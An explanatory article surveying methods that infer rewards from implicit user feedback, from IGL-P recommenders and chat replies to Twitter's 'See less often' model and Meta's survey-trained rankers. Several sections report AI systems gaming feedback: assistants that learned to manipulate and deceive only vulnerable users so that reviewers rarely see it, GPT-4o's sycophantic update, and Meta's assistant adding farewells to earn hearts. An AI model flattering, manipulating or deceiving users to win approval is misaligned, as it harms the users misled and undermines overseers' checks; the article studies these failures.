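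Direct reports of satisfaction raise a related problem. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes how hard it is to align these sparse reports with much more plentiful behavioural data, especially in a system that keeps learning from new interactions.

A like also depends on whether the user bothers to react. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) models a reaction, such as copying a chatbot's answer, as depending on both the user's preference and her decision to give feedback. The same distinction matters for recommendations. If satisfied viewers press "like" on 10% of funny images but only 1% of sad ones, a funny image that satisfies 20% of viewers gets likes from 2% of them, while a sad image that satisfies 80% gets likes from only 0.8%.

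The dislike button can help the learner find the better item. Suppose arousal and satisfaction are independent within each item, so A leaves the user aroused but unsatisfied 72% of the time, and on some of these occasions she presses "dislike" instead of clicking. If we ignore likes and set λ, the designer's estimate of how often dissatisfied users press the button, to 0.2, each dislike of A counts as −5. The three-state version then switches to B if she presses "dislike" on more than about 14% of these occasions. If she presses it on only 5%, A still has a decoded average of 0.68, against 0.30 for B.

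### Other assumptions that users may break

Arousal matters because it links a user's reaction to the item in a way that satisfaction doesn't explain. Ordinary user behaviour can also break IGL-P's other assumptions.

| IGL-P assumes that | Behaviour that would break this | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| A user reacts the same way to everything she enjoys | She presses "like" on jokes but not on recipes she enjoys as much | The policy shows her too many jokes |
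| A reaction reveals the reward with certainty | She often clicks by accident | The decoder misses her satisfaction |
| Random items leave her indifferent more than half the time | The service has already removed most items she would ignore | The decoder rewards the items she enjoys least |
| Dissatisfied users press "dislike" equally often on all items | She presses "dislike" on offensive images but only skips misleading ones | Misleading images appear to satisfy her |

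Maghakian and colleagues acknowledge some of these problems in their 2022 workshop paper. They write that every kind of reaction occurs by accident at some rate in the production data, so the assumption of perfect decoding doesn't hold there. The results from real users therefore show that the method can work when the assumption is only approximately true, but the proofs don't establish how far users can depart from it.

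Assuming indifference is easier to justify, because people ignore most of what a typical service could show them. The assumption is weaker when a service selects a few promising candidates before IGL-P chooses, since even random choices from a good shortlist may satisfy people.

IGL-P also needs users' habits to stay the same, because it interprets a new reaction by comparing it with earlier ones. In their conference slides, Maghakian and colleagues list changing interfaces and changing users as problems for hand-set weights. IGL-P does have an advantage over such weights, because its action predictor keeps training. If a redesign moves the "like" button to where people often press it by accident, likes become less useful for predicting which image a user saw, and the decoder eventually stops counting them.

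The decoder can't detect a change in what a reaction means in the same way. If users once clicked "like" on images they enjoyed and now click it on images that outrage them, a like may still identify the image just as well. The decoder would still treat the like as satisfaction, and further training would strengthen the mistake. The tests couldn't have revealed this because each user reacted only once.

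Users may also change their behaviour deliberately. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyses groups who rate some items higher than they believe they deserve, so that a recommender will show those items to more people. If a singer's fans agree to like all her songs, their likes identify her songs whether or not the fans enjoyed them, and IGL-P would tend to count those likes as satisfaction. A platform that values total engagement may have little reason to stop such a campaign, since the inflated ratings add to the total.

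### The case for a learned decoder

A learned decoder may be better than the alternatives even if it sometimes tracks something other than user satisfaction. Hand-set weights rely on the same ambiguous reactions, and AIhub describes the reward for the Windows images as the product of many years of costly trial and error. IGL-P achieved similar numbers of clicks and likes with much less data and almost no information about what the reactions meant.

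The designer of an IGL-P system still decides which reactions to record, names a definitely negative signal and sets λ, so AIhub's claim that IGL-P "eliminates the need for hand-engineering" goes too far. In Vowpal Wabbit, a machine-learning library that includes IGL, marking a reaction as definitely bad is optional, according to the documentation. A designer who skips this step gets only two reward states and could repeat the failure seen in the production test.

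Personal decoders help when people express the same feeling in different ways. The evidence comes from simulations, including the hundred users who gave the same words opposite meanings. But personal decoders don't help when people differ in what tempts them. Microsoft Research gives the example of older adults, who click on clickbait more often and would therefore get more of it from a policy that maximises clicks. If they clicked on everything, IGL-P would stop counting their clicks, because the clicks would carry no information about the item. If they click mainly on clickbait, their clicks identify it, and a decoder personalised to older adults would count those clicks as satisfaction.

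The strongest evidence for IGL-P is that real users gave it about 30% fewer dislikes than click maximisation, while also giving it more likes. A policy that had moved towards items like A would probably have received fewer likes, because in the constructed case switching from B to A triples clicks but cuts likes from 4% to 1% of views. Likes held up in both periods of the production test, so a large shift towards such items is unlikely unless likes themselves follow arousal.

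Pictures on a Windows screen may also be an easy case. They seldom provoke outrage or keep people looking longer than they intended, so people probably often enjoy the images that attract their attention. Political news is harder, because the posts that provoke the most replies may be the ones readers least want to see. IGL-P's only test on political news used simulated readers.

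## Learning from what users say next to a chat assistant

Chat assistant users react mostly in words. A user may write "thanks", rephrase her question, point out a mistake, or move on to something else. A system can learn much more from such replies than from a click, for instance that an answer was right but too long. An IGL learner starts without knowing what the replies mean and learns through interaction which ones follow good answers. Alternatively, a language model that can already interpret the words can infer from the reply whether the user is satisfied.

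### Replies with no stated meaning

Zhang and colleagues tried their 2024 method on 20,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. The learner chose one of five answers to each question. One answer came from a capable language model and counted as good. The other four came from a model about one sixtieth of its size and counted as bad. The researchers also had the larger model simulate the user, replying as someone who was satisfied after a good answer and dissatisfied after a bad one.

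The first 10,000 questions trained the action predictor, a language model that read the question, an answer and the user's reply, and estimated whether the user had received that answer. Only one of the five answers to each question is good, so a satisfied reply should give the good answer a posterior of 1, and a dissatisfied reply should give each bad answer a posterior of 1/4. The ramp separates these cases by rising from 0 at a posterior of 0.3 to 1 at 0.4. On the other 10,000 questions, the policy learned from the decoded rewards and improved. The average decoded reward stayed below the average true reward, as the theory predicts.

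Zhang and colleagues set α, the limit on the sum of the expected rewards, to 2.5, although the true sum was 1, so they didn't tune the ramp to the true share of good answers, which was one in five. At 2.5 the theory's two bounds meet at 0.4, which gives a ramp of zero width, so they chose a width of 0.1 themselves. The proof doesn't cover this choice, but it worked because good and bad answers were far apart.

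A complaint such as "you left out the second half of my question" points to one particular answer, as "boring car" did in the earlier example, so the decoder may count it as a success. This probably didn't happen often in the test, because it would have raised the decoded average above the true one. Real users may name specific faults more often than a simulated user does.

The action predictor also started from a pretrained model, which had already learned from text what thanks and complaints look like. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well IGL would learn the meaning of replies from scratch, as it did with pictures of digits.

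### Conversations with several turns

An assistant often asks a clarifying question or looks something up before it answers, and these steps determine which answers it can give. Zhang and colleagues (2026) extend IGL to such sequences. The system passes through a series of states, takes an action in each, and receives one reaction at the end. The latent reward depends on the user, the final state and the last action.

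To decode reactions in a final state, the learner needs to try random last actions there, but first it has to reach that state. The method has four steps:

- For each final state, the learner sets up a practice task with a reward of 1 for reaching that state and 0 otherwise. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm finds a policy that reaches it as often as possible. This step needs no reactions from users.
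- The learner drops states that it can seldom reach. If it sets its tolerance to 1%, it keeps the states it reached in at least 4% of trial runs. With high probability, no policy could reach a dropped state more than 6% of the time.
- It goes back to each remaining state, takes a random last action, records the reaction, and trains an action predictor for that state.
- It decodes later reactions with the ramp and learns a policy for the whole sequence from the decoded rewards.

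The regret bound grows as T^(3/4) instead of T^(2/3) because of the extra exploration. It also grows with the square root of the number of states, so quadrupling the number of states doubles it. This is manageable for a booking form, but in open conversation almost every exchange is a new state, so a designer would first have to group conversations into a small number of types.

The designer must supply the reward, c, for final states in which all actions are equally good. The decoder returns c whenever the posteriors are all close to 1/K. The theory uses the same c for all such states, which can be a problem.

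Suppose a support assistant can pass customers to a human agent, which satisfies 70% of them regardless of how the assistant words the handoff. If it answers the question itself, its best answer satisfies 50%. Zhang and colleagues suggest setting c to 0 for a conversation that ends in "I don't know". With that value, the assistant learns never to pass anyone on. With c set to 0.7, it passes customers on correctly, but it also learns that "I don't know" is better than its best answer.

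Zhang and colleagues first tested the method in a simulation with three steps and five actions. One action was right at every step, and 30% of users gave the opposite reaction to everyone else. Because the right action failed 10% of the time, the best policy earned 0.9³ = 0.729 on average, while random play would earn about 0.02. Over 40,000 episodes of policy learning, the average reward approached 0.70.

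The second test used roughly 3,700 dialogues about booking restaurants and films. The learner chose a clarifying question and then a booking. A language model had written the wrong options, which were questions that asked for too little detail and bookings with incorrect information. The average reward reached 0.95 out of 1. Bookings are an easy case, however, because they are either right or wrong, whereas a user asking for advice may prefer the answer that agrees with her.

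The theory also assumes that the user does not influence how the conversation moves from one state to the next. But in a chat, the user's next message is part of that process, and two users may respond very differently to the same clarifying question. Users also react throughout the conversation, but the method uses only their final reaction. Zhang and colleagues leave intermediate feedback to future work.

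Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, estimate how much each turn contributed to the outcome of a conversation. In tests on maths tutoring, document writing and medical recommendation, training converged better than with existing methods. Their method starts from an outcome signal, so it doesn't help to interpret what a user's reaction means.

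### Decoders that can read

IGL uses an assumption about random play to decide which reactions are good. A pretrained language model does not need that assumption because it can judge reactions by the ordinary meaning of their words. It has learned from text that people write "great" when they are pleased and "not again" when they are annoyed.

Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, tested this in a game with paid human players. The player and the model both saw ten abstract shapes, but only the player knew which three to five were the targets. She described the targets in her own words over up to 20 turns, and the model selected or deselected shapes. After each round of games, the model reviewed its own moves and classified what the player wrote next as positive or negative feedback. The prompt for this step contained only text, so the model couldn't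 check its choices against the pictures.

The best version then trained only on moves that had received positive feedback. Over six rounds, its share of successful games rose from 31% to 82%, and the average game length fell from 8.9 turns to 6.7. The study took four weeks and 7,230 games. Players might also have learned to give clearer instructions, so in the last round Chen and colleagues brought back the original model as a control. It succeeded in 33% of games, so the players' learning explains almost none of the gain.

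The decoder worked even while the model played the game badly. When people checked its judgements, more than 90% of the moves it had classed as positive had drawn a positive or neutral response. Versions that also learned from negative feedback did worse. Chen and colleagues explain that a negative reply rules out only one of a great many moves and doesn't identify the right one.

The game suits the method because the player is satisfied exactly when the model succeeds. She knows the answer and wants the model to find it, so she has no reason to praise a wrong selection.

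*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (2025) gives a condition under which feedback in words can replace a numerical reward. The learner considers several hypotheses η about the task, each of which assigns a reward r_η(a) to every action. A *verifier* measures how badly a piece of feedback fits a hypothesis. If η' is the true hypothesis, the condition is:

(r_η(a) − r_η'(a))² ≤ C · (average misfit of η − smallest possible average misfit)

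where C is a constant. In words, a hypothesis that is wrong about an action's reward must also fit the feedback on that action noticeably worse than the best fit. The theory then measures the difficulty of the problem by how long a series of actions can keep revealing something new about the rewards. Under this condition, the measure is no higher for a learner that reads feedback than for one that sees rewards, apart from a factor that depends on C. The condition fails if users praise a flattering answer as warmly as a correct one, because the feedback then fits both hypotheses equally well.

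### How much feedback conversations contain

In the game, almost every message responded to the model's last move. Ordinary conversations contain less feedback, and it is harder to find. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, examined the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 language models. They removed conversations that were offensive or not in English, which left 223. Of these, 77 contained feedback. They found 101 cases of feedback, only nine of which were praise.

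In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort the users' messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT.

| Type of message | Share of all user messages |
|---|---|
| First request in the conversation | 27.07% |
| New request | 40.40% |
| Another attempt, with feedback | 26.51% |
| Another attempt, without feedback | 4.77% |
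| Praise | 1.25% |

Don-Yehiya and colleagues explain that praise is rare because users gain nothing by thanking the model, whereas correcting it may get them a better answer. More than half of all messages after the first are new requests, which are ambiguous because a user may change the subject when she has what she wanted or when she has given up. The IGL guarantees for personalised feedback don't apply to these messages, because the guarantees require every reaction to reveal the reward with certainty.

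Language models also miss much of the feedback that people can see. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a model search for feedback in the conversations they had already annotated. It reported 134 cases, 58 of which matched the human annotations, for a precision of 43% and a recall of 58%. Many of the false alarms were debatable. For example, one user said he was interested in how the model worked, received an explanation, and asked whether he could build one on his own computer. The search counted this as a request for something missing from the answer, while the human annotator counted it as a new question.

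When the model identified feedback, however, it never confused praise with complaint, a distinction an IGL learner cannot get from the log. It had more difficulty deciding whether a message was feedback at all.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found the same weakness when they labelled every user turn in 109 conversations. With an improved prompt, GPT-4o-mini had a precision of 61% and a recall of 36%, so it missed almost two thirds of the feedback.

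### What training on the replies adds

Don-Yehiya and colleagues extracted 173,859 examples of feedback from the full collection of a million chats. They trained three models on 8,448 answers that users had praised. A human judge who didn't know which model had written which answer preferred the trained models to the originals in 69%, 81.5% and 77% of comparisons. The originals were base models, which have not yet been trained to hold a conversation, so training on any decent chat answers might have improved them. Automatic judges were less favorable to the two smaller models. One chose them in only 31% and 38% of comparisons, though Don-Yehiya and colleagues consider these judges unreliable for such small models.

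Liu and colleagues included the missing comparison, training two models on new answers that GPT-4o-mini had written for WildChat requests. One version used randomly chosen requests, and another used requests where the user had complained about the original reply. In a third, GPT-4o-mini also read the complaint before answering. They compared these with a method that uses only whether feedback was positive or negative, making answers that users had praised more likely and those they had complained about less likely.

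The table gives scores on two tests in which GPT-4 grades the answers. MT-Bench has 80 short questions written by researchers, and WildBench has longer, more detailed requests from real users.

| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Original answers with the sign of the feedback | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
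| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that take the complaint into account | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint gave the best results on the short questions. On the detailed requests, it did worse than ignoring the feedback, and Vicuna fell below its score without any training. One explanation Liu and colleagues offer is that such training teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes, which makes its answers worse when the user has already spelled out what she wants.

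Jin and colleagues report larger gains. They asked a model to rewrite its unsatisfactory answers using the user's follow-up message, then trained it to prefer the new version to the old. They also gave the model a *persona*, a short summary of what that user had seemed to want in earlier conversations. OpenAI's o3 model judged each answer against ChatGPT's original.

| Model | Preferred to ChatGPT's original answer |
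|---|---|
| Before training | 32.5% |
| Trained on rewrites made without the user's feedback | 46.3% |
| Trained on rewrites that use the feedback | 52.0% |
| The same, with the persona also supplied when answering | 54.9% |

Training on rewritten answers, even without the user's own words, produced most of the improvement, nearly 14 points. Including those words added about six more. On AlpacaEval, a standard test with no information about individual users, they raised the score only from 34.7% to 35.2%. Users' words therefore seem to help mainly with the preferences of the people who wrote them. Ten human participants preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's 72.6% of the time.

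The gains depended on filtering. Jin and colleagues discarded any rewrite that a separate reward model, which scores answers for quality, rated below the original, and they applied further quality checks to the data. On the tests based on real users, the gain over the untrained model was 23.4 points with filtering and 2.5 points without it. They report that the raw messages include harmful feedback, poor requests and feedback that contradicts what the user asked for earlier. The method therefore uses replies to suggest changes to an answer, but relies on the scores of a separately trained reward model to judge which changes are improvements.

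### Praise for answers that should not be given

A decoder can classify praise correctly and still reward the wrong behaviour. Liu and colleagues found that requests whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. In the conversations they read from this group, users often praised a model for not refusing an inappropriate request, and some used praise to encourage it to go further with a harmful task. Training on this feedback would teach a model to comply with such requests.

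How far praise can be trusted also depends on where it comes from. The requests that led to praise had the lowest average quality in the LMSYS data, which people produced while trying out and comparing models, but the highest in WildChat, where people used ChatGPT for everyday tasks. A developer who tested praise as a signal on one service could therefore be badly wrong about its reliability on another.

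### Training an assistant to earn hearts

The studies so far used stored conversations or a small game. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a chat assistant on its users' reactions and tested it on live users. Users of Meta AI can press and hold a message to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. About 0.1% of the assistant's messages receive one. Hearts are most common in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to end a conversation warmly.

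Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they seemed linked to lasting satisfaction. Users who gave hearts at a rate ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in their second week, compared with 5% for the same difference in thumbs-ups. This is a correlation, and people who want an AI companion may give more hearts and come back more often regardless of how good the answers are.

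They then trained a model to predict whether a message would receive a heart. A message without one counted as a negative example, so a useful answer that nobody reacted to was treated like a bad one. Across ten versions of the assistant, the predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. The model evidently predicts hearts well, but this doesn't show whether hearts measure satisfaction.

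Three versions of the assistant went through the same training for helpfulness and safety, with different weights on the predicted hearts. Each then answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on helpfulness | Weight on safety | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | – |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | +28% |

If the first version received hearts at the usual rate of 0.1%, the third received about 280 more hearts per million messages. Over 99.8% of its messages still got no heart, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the third version served most users better.

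Most visibly, the assistant became more positive and "bubbly". Han and colleagues also report that putting too much weight on hearts led it to add closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Users had been giving hearts when they said goodbye, so training on hearts taught the assistant to produce farewells. Once it was producing farewells because they had drawn hearts, a heart on a farewell probably became a worse sign of satisfaction, as Goodhart's law would predict.

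Hearts also conflicted with safety. Users seldom reward a refusal, even an appropriate one, so the predictor gave low scores to some valid refusals. Removing unsafe examples from its training data hardly helped, and Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward. Safety scores still fell in both versions trained on hearts, and the version with 28% more hearts lost the most on helpfulness. These results are less favourable than the paper's introduction, which states that hearts rose by up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

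### Finding the users who can be manipulated

Developers are likely to notice if an assistant becomes warmer with everyone, but behaviour that varies between users is harder to check. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) trained language models to earn good feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned extreme forms of manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to recognise those users and behaved properly with everyone else.

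A calculation with invented numbers shows why training favours manipulating only vulnerable users. Suppose half of ordinary answers get a thumbs-up. A manipulative answer raises that rate to 90% among the 2% of users who are vulnerable but lowers it to 20% among the rest, who find it off-putting. If the model manipulates everyone, the overall rate falls to 21.4%. If it manipulates only the vulnerable users, the rate rises to 50.8%. In that case, someone who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would see two manipulative ones on average and would have a 13% chance of seeing none.

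Recommenders that tamper with users' opinions gain by changing people over time, but here the model can gain from a single reaction, so looking only one step ahead gives no protection. Personalisation may make the problem worse, since a model with a summary of each user's history can more easily identify who will respond to flattery or pressure. But Williams and Carroll built the vulnerable users into their simulation, so their results don't measure how many real users would reward such behaviour.

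### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, then began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

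The update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI considers this signal useful in many cases, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but notes that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. It believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This resembles Meta's experiment, where giving more weight to hearts left less room for improving helpfulness and safety.

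OpenAI's usual checks before release didn't stop the update. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results. An A/B test is a poor safeguard against sycophancy, because users who press thumbs-up on agreeable answers during training are likely to prefer them in the test as well.

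OpenAI doesn't blame the sycophancy on the thumbs-up data alone. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added more recent training data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. No published comparison removes one change at a time, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up data. Meta's test is better evidence about cause because its three assistants differed only in the weight given to hearts.

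## Signals that tie the decoded reward to what users value

A log of hearts and thumbs-ups can't show whether the people who pressed them were glad of the answer. That information has to come from outside the log. One way to supply it is with an anchor, a signal whose meaning the designer assumes, such as the "dislike" button. She can then estimate what other reactions, such as clicks and replies, mean from how often they occur together with the anchor. If her assumption about the anchor is wrong, her estimates for the other reactions will also be wrong.

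### Twitter's "See less often" button

Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, built a model of this kind for Twitter's notifications. Twitter's algorithm sent users messages such as "Users A, B and C just liked this tweet", usually less than once a day. A user could open the notification from her phone's home screen or click on it in the app, then like the tweet, retweet it, reply, or just read it. In the app she could also press "See less often".

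The hidden variable V is 1 if the user values the notification and 0 if she doesn't. It is a latent reward with two states, so indifference and dislike both count as 0. The anchor is the button, and the assumption that gives it a meaning is

P(V = 1 | user presses "See less often") = 0

The model also places three conditions on the button:

- Users press it at different rates on valued and unwanted notifications, whatever else they do.
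- Pressing it doesn't cause any of the other recorded behaviours. This is plausible because the press is usually the last thing a user does with a notification.
- Once she has pressed it, knowing whether she clicked first adds nothing about whether she valued the notification. This follows automatically if nobody ever presses the button on a valued one.

The second condition implies that, among users who reached an unwanted notification in the same way, for instance by clicking, those who replied to it are just as likely to press the button as those who didn't.

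### From one button to every other reaction

To illustrate the estimation with invented numbers, suppose the algorithm sends 100,000 notifications and users value half of them. They click on 10,000, and we want to know how many of those clicks were on notifications they didn't value.

For this step, Milli and colleagues use a second log, in which Twitter picked the notifications at random, and assume that users valued none of them. If users clicked on 4% of the random notifications, they should also have clicked on 4% of the 50,000 unwanted ones in the main log, or 2,000. The other 8,000 clicks in the main log, 80% of the total, were on notifications that users valued.

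Now suppose users pressed "See less often" on 80 of the 10,000 notifications they clicked. All 80 presses must fall among the 2,000 unwanted ones, so the press rate there is 4%, and each press stands for 25 unwanted notifications. If 1,000 of the clicked notifications led to a reply, and two of these also led to a press, then about 50 were unwanted and users valued the remaining 95%. The general rule is:

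P(V = 0 | behaviour) = (share of notifications with this behaviour that lead to a press) / (press rate on unwanted notifications)

The calculation uses a separate press rate for each way of reaching the notification.

The button therefore gives meaning to replies, retweets and reading time, but the estimate for clicks comes from the comparison with random notifications. This comparison resembles the 2021 IGL method, which assumes random actions seldom satisfy anyone, and it has a similar weakness. Milli and colleagues warn that if an algorithm has learned to attract clicks, people may click on its choices more often for reasons other than value. The assumption that users value half of the notifications is also arbitrary, but it matters less because changing it rescales the estimates without greatly affecting how behaviours compare.

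### What the Twitter model estimated

Milli and colleagues compared three versions of the model, each fitted to three days of data from millions of users. The first treats all behaviours as independent once V is known. The second adds technical requirements, such as having to open a tweet before replying to it. The third, the full model, also lets the press rate depend on whether the user clicked or opened the notification. The table gives the estimated probability that a user valued a notification, given each behaviour.

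| Behaviour | Independent | Requirements only | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns off notifications | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clicks | 0 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Opens from home screen | 0 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Watches video | 0 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Replies | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Likes | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweets | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Stays more than 20 seconds | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Quotes the tweet | 1 | 1 | 1 |

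In the second version, most behaviours lower the estimated probability that the user valued the notification, because people often click to find out what a tweet is about before they decide to see less of its kind. Suppose in the example above users press the button on 2% of all unwanted notifications, but on 4% of the unwanted ones they click. A model that applies the 2% rate to clicked notifications would estimate that 4,000 of them were unwanted, when the true number is 2,000.

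The full model can also learn from combinations of behaviours. If a user opens a notification from her home screen and then spends a long time in the app, the estimated probability that she valued the notification is 0.91. If she clicks on it inside the app and stays just as long, the probability is only 0.64, since she was already there for some other reason. A formula that adds fixed points for each behaviour can't make this distinction.

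Milli and colleagues consider the order of the estimates reasonable, but they added the link between clicks and the button after an earlier version gave results they found implausible, so the agreement with their expectations is partly built in. Some estimates are also doubtful, because people quote tweets to mock them, and a long tweet takes more than 20 seconds to read whether or not it was worth reading. For users who turn off notifications, the raw estimate was −0.07, which is impossible for a probability and suggests that the model's assumptions don't hold exactly. The researchers replaced it with 0.

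The paper also lists stronger checks: interviewing users about why they press a button, comparing the estimates with survey answers, or seeing whether more people complain or leave once Twitter ranks by estimated value. It reports only the check on the order of the estimates. It does use what was known about users' motives to reject the like button as an anchor, because people also liked tweets to bookmark them or to end a conversation. Meta AI users did something similar with hearts.

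### When unhappy users stay silent

Each press of the "definitely negative" signal in Maghakian and colleagues' IGL-P also stands for several dissatisfied reactions. In IGL-P, the designer chooses a single press rate for everyone, while the Twitter model estimates its press rates from data and allows them to differ between people who clicked and people who didn't. However, the Twitter model gives a reply the same meaning for every user, while IGL-P can learn that two people use replies differently.

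Both methods give wrong estimates when some kinds of dissatisfaction seldom lead users to press the button. In the example, 1,000 replies came with two presses, and the model estimated that users had valued 95% of the notifications they replied to. Suppose that 400 of the replies actually came from people arguing with tweets they would rather not have seen. These users press the button only 0.5% of the time, because they may not want to see less of an argument they are in, or may not think of the button. The log would still contain 1,000 replies and two presses, but users would have valued only 60% of the notifications.

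IGL-P has more trouble with a user who never presses "dislike". If her angry replies identify the tweets that provoked them, the decoder counts each reply as a full success. The Twitter model would assign her replies the average value of a reply, which is too high for her but reflects other users' "dislike" presses.

The error grows when a system optimises the estimate. A ranking algorithm that estimates 95% of replies are valuable will show more tweets that start arguments. Suppose this raises the share of unwanted tweets among those with replies from 40% to 80%. At a press rate of 0.5%, 1,000 replies now come with four presses. If the model still assumes a rate of 4%, it estimates that 100 were unwanted and 90% were valued. The algorithm has moved towards the items for which the anchor works worst, but the estimated valued share has fallen only from 95% to 90%, while the true share has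 fallen from 60% to 20%.

An anchor can also fail in the other direction, when people press it on things they value. A user might press "See less often" because she enjoys an author's tweets but gets too many of them. People can also press buttons strategically. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2019 study of Twitter users who reported or dismissed tweets to help their own account or a cause. Some platforms limit how much such signals count, or give less weight to users who misuse them.

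### Low use of controls

Cunningham and colleagues based their paper on a workshop with 18 participants from industry and academia, who represented seven large platforms. Most of the platforms said that at most a few percent of users ever used controls such as "see less like this" or a topic filter. One had increased that share as much as tenfold by making the controls easier to find.

Many people seem to accept whichever setting they are given, so leaving a setting unchanged is poor evidence that they are content with it. According to an internal Meta document disclosed in a court case, only 0.72% of people hid like counts on posts when they had to turn this option on, but 35% left them hidden when Meta made that the default.

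A dislike button that people rarely press can still be useful if a model learns from it what other users would dislike. In 2022, Facebook found that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. It trained a model on signals such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post, and used the predicted chance of a dislike in ranking. Compared with a control group, survey scores for posts being "worth your time" rose by 3.3%, and scores for helping people understand political issues rose by 3.9%. The prevalence of inflammatory viral posts fell by 8–10%. The survey gains are good evidence for the dislike signal because Facebook measured them separately from the button.

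### Training a model on survey answers

A platform can also pick views at random and ask users about them. A random sample includes people who scroll without ever pressing a button, so survey answers tie the decoded reward to a more representative set of users than voluntary reactions do. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual items.

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a recent version for short videos. In randomly selected viewing sessions each day, Meta asks users, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", on a scale from 1 to 5. It reduces the answers to two classes and trains a small model to predict the class from information about the user and the video and from the reactions that the main ranking model already predicts. Videos with high predicted interest get a modest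 boost and those with low predicted interest move down, so a few thousand answers a day can influence the ranking for everyone.

Meta compared the model with its earlier rule for inferring interests from behaviour:

| Measure | Earlier rule | Survey-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Given the earlier rule's precision, more than half of the videos it identified as matching a user's interests did not match them, according to the users themselves. The company reports that in an A/B test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The ratings appear to come from the kind of question whose answers the model was trained to predict, so they don't show whether people were more satisfied in ways the question misses. For example, a viewer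 can truthfully answer that a video matches her interests and still wish she had stopped watching an hour ago.

Predicting answers for individual posts is difficult. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If the relation is linear, a post whose prediction is two standard deviations above the mean will, on average, score only 0.4 standard deviations above the mean when users answer. A correlation this small can still matter across billions of views, but it leaves most of the variation between posts unexplained.

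Non-response can also bias the survey results. Meta gives more weight to answers from the kinds of people who seldom respond, but weighting can correct only for recorded differences, such as age or how often someone uses the app. Suppose half of a group is satisfied, and satisfied members answer 4% of surveys while the others answer 2%. The survey will measure satisfaction at 67%, and weighting by age or usage won't correct the error if members don't differ in either.

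### Choosing the question

Designers have the most influence when they choose the question. Workshop participants often got different answers from asking users whether a post angered them and from asking whether it would anger others. Some questions barely distinguish between posts because nearly everyone answers 4 or 5. YouTube dealt with this by using a scale from "not good" through "good" to "absolutely outstanding".

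Platforms also look for survey questions whose answers agree with something they already want. Cunningham and colleagues report that companies can experiment with wording until the answers to an innocuous question justify a more controversial ranking change. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose "Is this post good for the world?" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. That may have been a good reason, but a survey question chosen this way isn't an independent measure of what users want.

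In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues designed a survey question at Meta to predict whether users come back. It asks them how likely they are to return to the platform for similar posts. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries, covering skipped videos as well as watched ones. The answers predicted next-day returns better than reactions or two other survey questions did, and retention and engagement improved in a 14-day A/B test.

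Bakhshi and colleagues compared averages within a type of content and found that users' answers about how likely they were to return had a correlation of 0.63 with their answers about whether a video was worth their time. The two measures overlap but are far from interchangeable. Someone with a habit she would like to break could truthfully answer that she is very likely to return and that the video was not worth her time. A platform that ranks by the first answer will show her more of what keeps the habit going. Answers about returning tie the decoded reward to return visits, and they measure satisfaction only to the extent that satisfaction brings people back.

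### Inferring value from return visits

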